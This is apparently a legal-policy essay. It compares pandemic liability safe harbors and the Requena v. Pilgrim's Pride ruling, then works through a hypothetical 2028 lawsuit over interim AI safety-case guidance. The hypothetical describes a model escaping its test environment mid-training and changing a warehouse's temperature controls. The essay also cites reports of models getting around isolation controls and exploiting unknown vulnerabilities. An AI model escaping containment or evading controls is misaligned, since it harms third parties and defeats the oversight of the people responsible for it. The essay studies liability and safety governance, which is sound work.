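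Under the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code's *Liability During Pandemic Emergency* (2021), a plaintiff who relies on guidance must prove that the business knowingly failed to follow it, and either refused to comply or showed "flagrant disregard". A plaintiff can instead prove that the business knowingly failed to warn about or fix a dangerous condition. In both cases, the plaintiff needs "reliable scientific evidence" that the failure caused the infection.

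| State | Which version counts | What happens if sources conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Guidance "at the time the cause of action accrued" | A good faith effort to follow "any one of those sources" is enough |
| Oklahoma | Guidance "applicable at the time of the alleged exposure" | Conduct "consistent with any applicable guidance" is enough |
| Texas | Guidance on "the date that the individual was exposed to the disease" | A good faith effort to follow "at least one conflicting order, rule, or declaration" is enough |

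The date a state uses can change which advice applies. Suppose a worker was exposed on April 1, an agency tightened its advice on April 3, and the worker fell ill on April 6. Texas and Oklahoma would use the old advice. Florida might use the new advice, because a claim usually accrues when the injury occurs, even though the business could not have followed that advice on April 1.

The conflict clauses are useful because a business cannot obey two incompatible instructions. According to the West Orange Chamber of Commerce's *Securing Florida's Future*, for example, a business that follows OSHA's guideline when the CDC's differs would probably have a defense. But Florida's wording covers any case with more than one authoritative source, whether or not the sources conflict. If the CDC recommended masks and distancing and the county recommended only distancing, a business could follow both by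 requiring masks and distancing. Read literally, Florida's law would still protect the business if it followed only the county's guidance.

This can let businesses rely on old advice even though the law refers to current guidance. If the county copied the CDC's advice in March and the CDC corrected it in July, a Florida business could follow the March text and remain protected until the county made the same correction. The Texas clauses handle this better because they apply only where the sources conflict, although lawyers could still argue about whether a stricter recommendation conflicts with a weaker one.

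### What happened in court

Maria Hernandez had worked for decades at a Pilgrim's Pride poultry plant in Lufkin, Texas. On April 23, 2020, a supervisor sent her to work in a refrigerated staging area next to departments where many workers were catching COVID-19. She died on May 8, her sixty-fourth birthday. Her children sued in June 2020, but the law Texas passed a year later applied retroactively.

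In *Requena v. Pilgrim's Pride Corporation* (2022), a federal magistrate judge found enough evidence for a jury to find that the company had knowingly refused to follow CDC standards. A coworker had testified that the company did not break up groups in the lunchroom or follow its own staggered schedule. The judge called the conflict clause "slightly confusing" because it was unclear which side had to prove a conflict. He treated it as an affirmative defense, so the company had to prove a conflict, and it had no evidence that it had ignored the distancing advice because of some other standard.

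The family still lost. Its expert estimated that Hernandez was 33 times more likely to have caught the virus at the plant than elsewhere, but would not say that the company's failure to follow guidance had caused her infection. No precaution would have eliminated her risk, so she might have been infected anyway.

The judge referred to "CDC standards" without identifying a document or date, so the ruling did not test the clause on versions. The version could have mattered because the joint guidance for meat plants came out three days after Hernandez moved to the cooler, and she may have worked there for several more days. The judge addressed changing advice only in a footnote about masks, noting that interim guidance from the World Health Organization on April 6, 2020, had advised reserving medical masks for health care workers.

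Other suits in Texas did not settle how the clause works. In March 2023 the Fifth Circuit ruled against seven workers at a Tyson plant in Amarillo because they had not alleged facts suggesting that Tyson's negligence caused their infections, according to SHRM's *Meatpacking Company Wins Lawsuit Concerning COVID-19 Infections*. In *Garcia v. Swift Beef Company* (2022), the same court threw out a dismissal under the Texas law because the company had not shown that the case belonged in federal court, and it did not consider whether the workers had a valid claim.

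In August 2025, an appeals court revived negligence claims by a deceased worker's estate, holding that federal poultry law did not preempt them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tyson Foods Loses Appeal in Worker's Covid-19 Death Lawsuit* (2025). *The Texas Pandemic Defense* (Canto, 2024), a review for a law firm that defends such suits, therefore overstates the effect of the Texas statutes when it concludes that they have "eliminated" COVID-related litigation.

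Canto infers mainly from the small number of reported cases that the liability laws deterred suits, but plaintiffs faced other obstacles too. *Essential but Ignored*, a law review article on the meatpacking suits, also blames workers' compensation rules and courts' willingness to leave safety questions to agencies. Proving where someone caught a common virus would have been difficult under ordinary negligence law as well. An AI developer's logs might make causation easier to prove, and courts would then have to spend more time deciding which guidance applied.

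### Fixed and moving references

Florida used both fixed and moving references in the same law. Its guidance clause follows official advice as it changes, but one of its definitions refers to a definition in federal law "as that definition exists on the effective date of this act".

A fixed reference keeps another body from rewriting the state's law. This works well for defining a type of clinic but badly for safety advice, because people injured by a mistake in the advice may have no claim until the legislature acts again.

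A moving reference avoids that delay but raises the stakes of each revision. Florida's *COVID-19-related claims against health care providers* (2024) defines "authoritative guidance" as "nonbinding instructions or recommendations" from governments, professional organizations and similar sources. An agency that thought it was only offering advice could therefore change who can recover damages. Companies would have more reason to lobby over the wording, and the agency might become slower to publish or correct it.

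Firms also need time to adopt a new version. Ohio's cybersecurity law gives them one year, while the test under the Texas pandemic law is whether a business had "a reasonable opportunity and ability" to follow the guidance. A court could expect a plant to put up warning signs within days but allow weeks for new barriers, so the business can't be sure of its deadline. Companies are equally unsure of theirs under Utah's cybersecurity law.

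### Expiry dates and duties to review

An expiry date prevents a temporary protection from lasting just because nobody repeals it. Alabama's civil immunity applied from March 13, 2020, until December 31, 2021, according to the *COVID-19 Liability Shield chart* (2025). Texas tied its protection to a disaster declared by the governor, which fits the length of an emergency better but leaves the end date to one official. Florida's general provision has no end date and was still in the 2026 statutes.

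Legislators can also extend a protection. The MPL Association's *State Government COVID-19 Activities Compendium* describes a health care immunity that would lapse on May 1, 2023, unless the legislature renewed it. Legislators must at least decide to renew a protection, but the businesses that benefit from it are likely to be better organized than the people who may be injured later.

When a safe harbor expires, the custom it created remains. If the safe harbor at level 2 lapsed, a developer could argue that level 2 was what everyone did. In the testing example, the developer might still move up to the efficient level, depending on how courts treated that argument. If courts were as uncertain about level 2 as they originally were about level 3, the chance of liability would be 50 percent at level 2 and 10 percent at level 3. Level 2 would then cost the developer $10 million and level 3 only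 $6.8 million, so it would move up to level 3. If courts treated custom as conclusive, it would stay at level 2.

Ending the protection abruptly can be hard on firms. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argues that large swings between certainty and uncertainty are probably worse than steady, moderate uncertainty. He also warns that arguments for certainty usually favor some parties over others. A legislature could soften the change by weakening the protection in stages, for example by turning immunity into a rebuttable presumption before removing it. People injured during that period would bear part of the cost.

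A duty to review applies to the content of the guidance, not the protection attached to it. Neither Florida's general provision nor the Texas law requires anyone to check whether the advice still works. A deadline would require the issuer to check, but an understaffed agency might reissue the same text with a new date, making old advice appear current. The duty would be stronger if the safe harbor weakened whenever the agency missed its deadline. Firms would then lose protection through no fault of their own, but they would also have a reason to press the agency to finish its review.

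### Limits on evidence and room for better methods

A legislature can let a regulator publish ambitious advice without making every recommendation a legal duty. The Texas law creates no new right to sue, so a business is not liable merely for ignoring guidance. A stronger limit would bar plaintiffs from offering the guidance as evidence at all. Regulators might then write more candidly about dangers, but injured people would lose evidence that the firm had been warned, and private lawsuits would no longer help the regulator get its advice followed.

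When a Florida judge decides whether a business is immune, the parties may offer only evidence about its effort to comply, a limit that favors defendants. An internal email showing that managers knew the official advice was inadequate would probably be irrelevant at that stage, because they could still have sincerely tried to follow it. The limit makes early dismissal cheaper but hurts plaintiffs whose best evidence concerns what the business knew.

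An equivalence clause protects a firm that uses a different method and can show that the method works at least as well. British approved codes allow this. In the testing example, if such a clause reduced the inventor's chance of liability from 50 to 10 percent, the new containment method would cost the inventor $5.4 million. Level 3 would cost $6 million, so the inventor would adopt the new method.

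If a regulator decides in advance whether the new method is equivalent, the firm gets certainty, but the regulator needs enough expert staff to evaluate methods nobody else has used. If a court decides after an accident, the regulator has less to do, but the firm takes a larger risk. Putting the burden of proof on the firm gives injured people some protection against a weak substitute, since the firm usually has the test results. The rule also has to require equal safety against every relevant danger, including accidents and deliberate deception.

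## A lawsuit over interim AI safety case guidance, worked through

### Guidance that already exists

Guidance on writing safety cases for frontier AI is openly provisional, and much of it comes from bodies that cannot enforce it. In 2024 AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, published a template for one part of a safety case, the argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* offers the template for "some current AI systems", and the paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), acknowledges that no ready-made method existed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's SB 53, reports that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The developer of such a model could no longer honestly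 make the inability argument.

In its September 2026 guidelines on training, OpenAI says developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

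*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes some concrete guidelines. One calls for a dissent report, in which another employee looks for holes in the safety case and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still introducing these practices internally and expected them to keep changing over the following weeks.

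OpenAI has also promised to update its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. When announcing the framework, OpenAI (2026) said that some of its internal practices went beyond current legal requirements, which could help it argue that breaking its own policy is not necessarily negligent.

In October 2026 AISI warned that recent progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, during development. No statute backs its advice. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of Parliament, notes that AISI is not a regulator and lists the absence of safety evidence before release among ten gaps in the British system. The committee thinks a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. If Parliament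 created one, courts would need a way to judge whether a developer had met it, and AISI's best practice would be an obvious reference.

### A hypothetical accident in September 2028

In this invented case, an American state agency publishes version 1 of its safety case guidance in January 2027 and promises to revise it within eighteen months. Version 1 recommends that developers write a safety case before each major training run, showing that the model cannot break out of its test environment and damage other systems. It also lists five escape tests to run before training starts and recommends a dissent report like OpenAI's.

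In March 2028 the agency circulates a draft of version 2, which recommends repeating the tests every week because a model can learn to escape during training. The agency then loses several staff and misses its July deadline. In September, month twenty, a model escapes halfway through a training run and changes the temperature settings at a cold-storage warehouse. Food worth $30 million, owned by the warehouse company, spoils, and the company sues the developer.

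Suppose the developer is one of these three companies:

- **Alder** followed version 1 exactly. Its model passed all five tests before training, and Alder did not repeat them. The dissent report warned that the model might learn to escape later in the run. The training team replied that version 1 did not call for repeat tests.
- **Birch** departed from version 1. It dropped two tests that it considered uninformative, ran the other three every week, and cut the test environment off from the internet except for one monitored connection. Its safety case explained why this was safer, and an outside reviewer agreed. The model escaped through a flaw in the connection's software that nobody had known about.
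- **Cedar** ignored version 1. It ran no escape tests, wrote no safety case and relied on a standard test environment.

### Ordinary negligence

None of the three could plausibly call an escape unforeseeable. The Hugging Face break-in happened two years before the warehouse accident. In that break-in, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

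The case against Alder concerns the timing of its tests. Suppose weekly tests would have cost $200,000 over the run and cut the chance of such an accident from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected harm they would have prevented is

1.5% × $30 million = $450,000

This is more than twice their cost, so reasonable care required them under Geistfeld's test. The warehouse would offer the draft of version 2 to show that Alder had notice of the danger, and the dissent report to show that someone at Alder had spotted it.

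Alder would reply that it had followed the official guidance in effect, that the agency's experts had chosen to put the tests before training, and that a draft can change. Jurors may well find this persuasive, but Alder would probably still lose. Compliance is only evidence of care, and a good expert could explain how a model changes during training and why weekly tests were practical. Alder's answer to the dissent report is also weak, because it addressed what the guidance recommended and not whether the danger was real.

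At Birch's trial, the warehouse's lawyers would show the jury version 1 and ask why Birch had skipped two official tests. The question would hurt Birch's defense, but the tests measure what a model can do, and the accident came from a flaw in the connection's software. Unless the skipped tests would have exposed that flaw, skipping them did not cause the damage. Birch's expert could also show the jury a safety case, written before the accident, that explained why the company skipped them. Birch would probably win, after paying a lot for expert testimony.

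Choi suggests that courts could hold AI developers to customary care, as they traditionally hold doctors, because practices are changing too fast for a single standard of reasonableness. This rule would make Birch's defense easier. Where practitioners disagree, following a minority school of thought can satisfy the customary care standard, so Birch would need to show only that its approach was accepted, not that it was better. But the rule would also help Alder. If most developers in 2028 tested only before training, Alder could defend itself by showing that it had done the same, and the warehouse could no longer rely on *The T. J. Hooper* to argue that the custom itself was negligent.

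Cedar's carelessness is the easiest to prove, but version 1 is poor evidence against Cedar. Cedar's expert could run the five tests on a copy of the model saved before the run. If it passed them all, as Alder's model did, following version 1 would not have prevented the accident. The warehouse would then have to argue that Cedar should have tested weekly, and its own expert could test copies saved later in the run. If the model started failing in week six, Cedar would probably lose because of the same omission as Alder. It would also face a greater risk of punitive damages, since it could not show that it had considered the danger at all.

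All three trials depend on experts, and many of the best qualified have ties to the industry. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that close professional and social connections between frontier developers and leading researchers could limit how far courts can rely on expert testimony. By the time Carnegie published *Trust but Verify*, for example, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. A lawyer cross-examining either of them would raise this, though it does not make their views wrong. A former official who had worked on version 1 might be a more independent witness for Alder, but would have to admit that the agency already planned to change the advice.

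### With a safe harbor

Now suppose state law protects any developer that proves it followed the current version of the guidance. Version 1 is two months overdue for revision but still current, so Alder wins, the dissent report no longer matters, and the warehouse bears the $30 million loss.

The missed deadline might not have affected the result. If the agency had published version 2 on time and the law gave developers a year to adopt it, as Ohio's cybersecurity law does, Alder could have relied on version 1 until July 2029. The delay would matter if developers had to adopt version 2 immediately. It would also matter if the protection weakened whenever the agency missed a deadline, because Alder might then have only a rebuttable presumption by September, and the dissent report would help the warehouse overcome it.

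Unless the law has an equivalence clause, Birch gets no protection because it skipped two tests, and it has to go through a full trial although its precautions were better than Alder's. A company lawyer comparing the two approaches in 2027 would have had good reason to recommend Alder's. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that even conditional liability shields could "ossify the development of safety practices". Cedar does not qualify either, so its case stays the same.

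### When neither side can use the guidance

A legislature could instead bar both sides from offering the guidance as evidence. Alder would lose its best exhibit and have to defend its tests on their merits. Its safety case would probably mention version 1 throughout, so the judge would have to decide how much of it to black out. The training team's reply to the dissent report would be especially hard to redact, because without the references to version 1, the jury would see the report's warning but no answer to it.

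Birch would benefit most, because the warehouse could no longer point out that Birch had skipped official tests. The warehouse would lose little in its case against Cedar, since version 1 would not have prevented the accident.

Even with the bar in place, the jury might still hear what the document recommends. If most developers had started running the five tests because of version 1, an expert could truthfully testify that careful developers ran them, without mentioning the agency. The legislature would have to decide whether to bar that testimony too, which would be hard to justify because it would hide the industry's practice from the jury.

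| Developer | Ordinary negligence | Safe harbor for following the current version | Neither side can use the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Probably liable | Not liable | Probably liable, with a weaker defense |
| Birch | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, but only after a full trial unless its method counts as equivalent | Probably not liable, with an easier defense |
| Cedar | Probably liable for not testing every week | Same as under ordinary negligence | Same as under ordinary negligence |

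### Goals and lists of tests

Alder could follow version 1 exactly, because it listed tests. If the agency had only said that developers should show the model cannot damage outside systems at any point in the run, Alder would have had to repeat the tests or explain why it did not need to, since results from before training cannot support a claim about the whole run. Birch would not have departed from that guidance.

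A goal is harder to use in a safe harbor. Alder could not have qualified by producing five test results, and the court would have had to decide whether its argument was sound. That would bring back most of the trial the legislature wanted to avoid. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for more definite standards, arguing that courts face greater uncertainty about liability without common ones. Under the proposal, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels, with safeguards for each, within six months. Juries would find such a scale easier to apply than a goal, but one written in six months is likely to need early correction.

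Templates have a similar drawback. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) presents safety cases as a way for developers to carry out the plans in their safety frameworks. A team that has never written a safety case will find a template very helpful, but it can also fill one in without asking whether the argument fits its own model.

Regulators could instead ask developers to disclose their choices. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI and run its own evaluations. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that this access is necessary but not enough. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but the law does not compel them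 to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. If regulators had used version 1 to ask developers when they would stop testing and why, Alder would have had to defend its weakest decision before the accident.

### Fear of writing down doubts

After the accident, Alder's lawyers would wish that nobody had written the dissent report. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, because the records might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. A candid safety case is especially useful to a plaintiff because it sets out the developer's reasoning, evidence and known doubts in one place.

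A recorded doubt hurts a developer mainly if nobody acts on it. Suppose Birch's dissent report had questioned the remaining internet connection, and Birch had responded by monitoring it. The report would then help Birch by showing that it took criticism seriously. A nervous developer therefore has the most reason to leave out the doubts it lacks the resources to resolve, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about when revising the guidance.

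However, a company that avoids formal documents still leaves evidence. The staff warnings that OpenAI ignored before the Hugging Face break-in became public without any safety case. Executives had told the two employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the company could release its models on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Those emails could be at least as useful to a plaintiff as Alder's dissent report, and a careful written response would have given OpenAI evidence for its defense.

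Some developers also have to put their plans in writing. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all require frontier developers to make and carry out plans for managing risks from internal use. Developers can still choose how frankly to write these plans.

Employees may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they wrote to the company's safety overseers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases program. The three acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. Whichever version is right, a dissent report is of little use if its writer fears being too critical.

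There is also evidence that companies sometimes disclose safety problems despite the legal risk. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the incidents in September and was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. OpenAI published them even though potential plaintiffs could quote each disclosure.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest several ways for legislatures to protect candor. A law could require companies to investigate and document risks, or treat doing so as evidence that they were not negligent. But the second rule would reward Alder for documenting a warning it ignored, unless courts also considered how the company had responded. Legislatures could also adopt strict liability for certain risks, so that the warehouse would not need to prove carelessness and Alder would have less to fear from its own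 records. A safe harbor also protects candor, because Alder keeps its protection whatever the dissent report contains, but it leaves Alder with no liability-related reason to act on the warning.

### Safety cases for driverless cars

Developers of autonomous vehicles already use safety cases, according to *Safety case template for frontier AI*, so a ruling on one of those safety cases would be the closest precedent for the warehouse's suit. Neither Choi nor van der Merwe and colleagues cite such a ruling in their 2024 articles on AI liability. Courts get few chances to make one because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims. They also note that a final judgment can take several years or even decades, so the agency might be working on version 4 by the time a court decided the warehouse's case.

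A court that did weigh a driverless car's safety case might also have little official guidance to compare it with. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July the Trump administration was still developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

In the warehouse's suit, such a ruling could settle whether the jury may see the safety case and whether the plaintiff may quote the doubts in it. It would be less useful for deciding whether the safety case's argument was good enough, because jurors who drive know much more about stopping for a pedestrian than about keeping a model contained for a whole training run.
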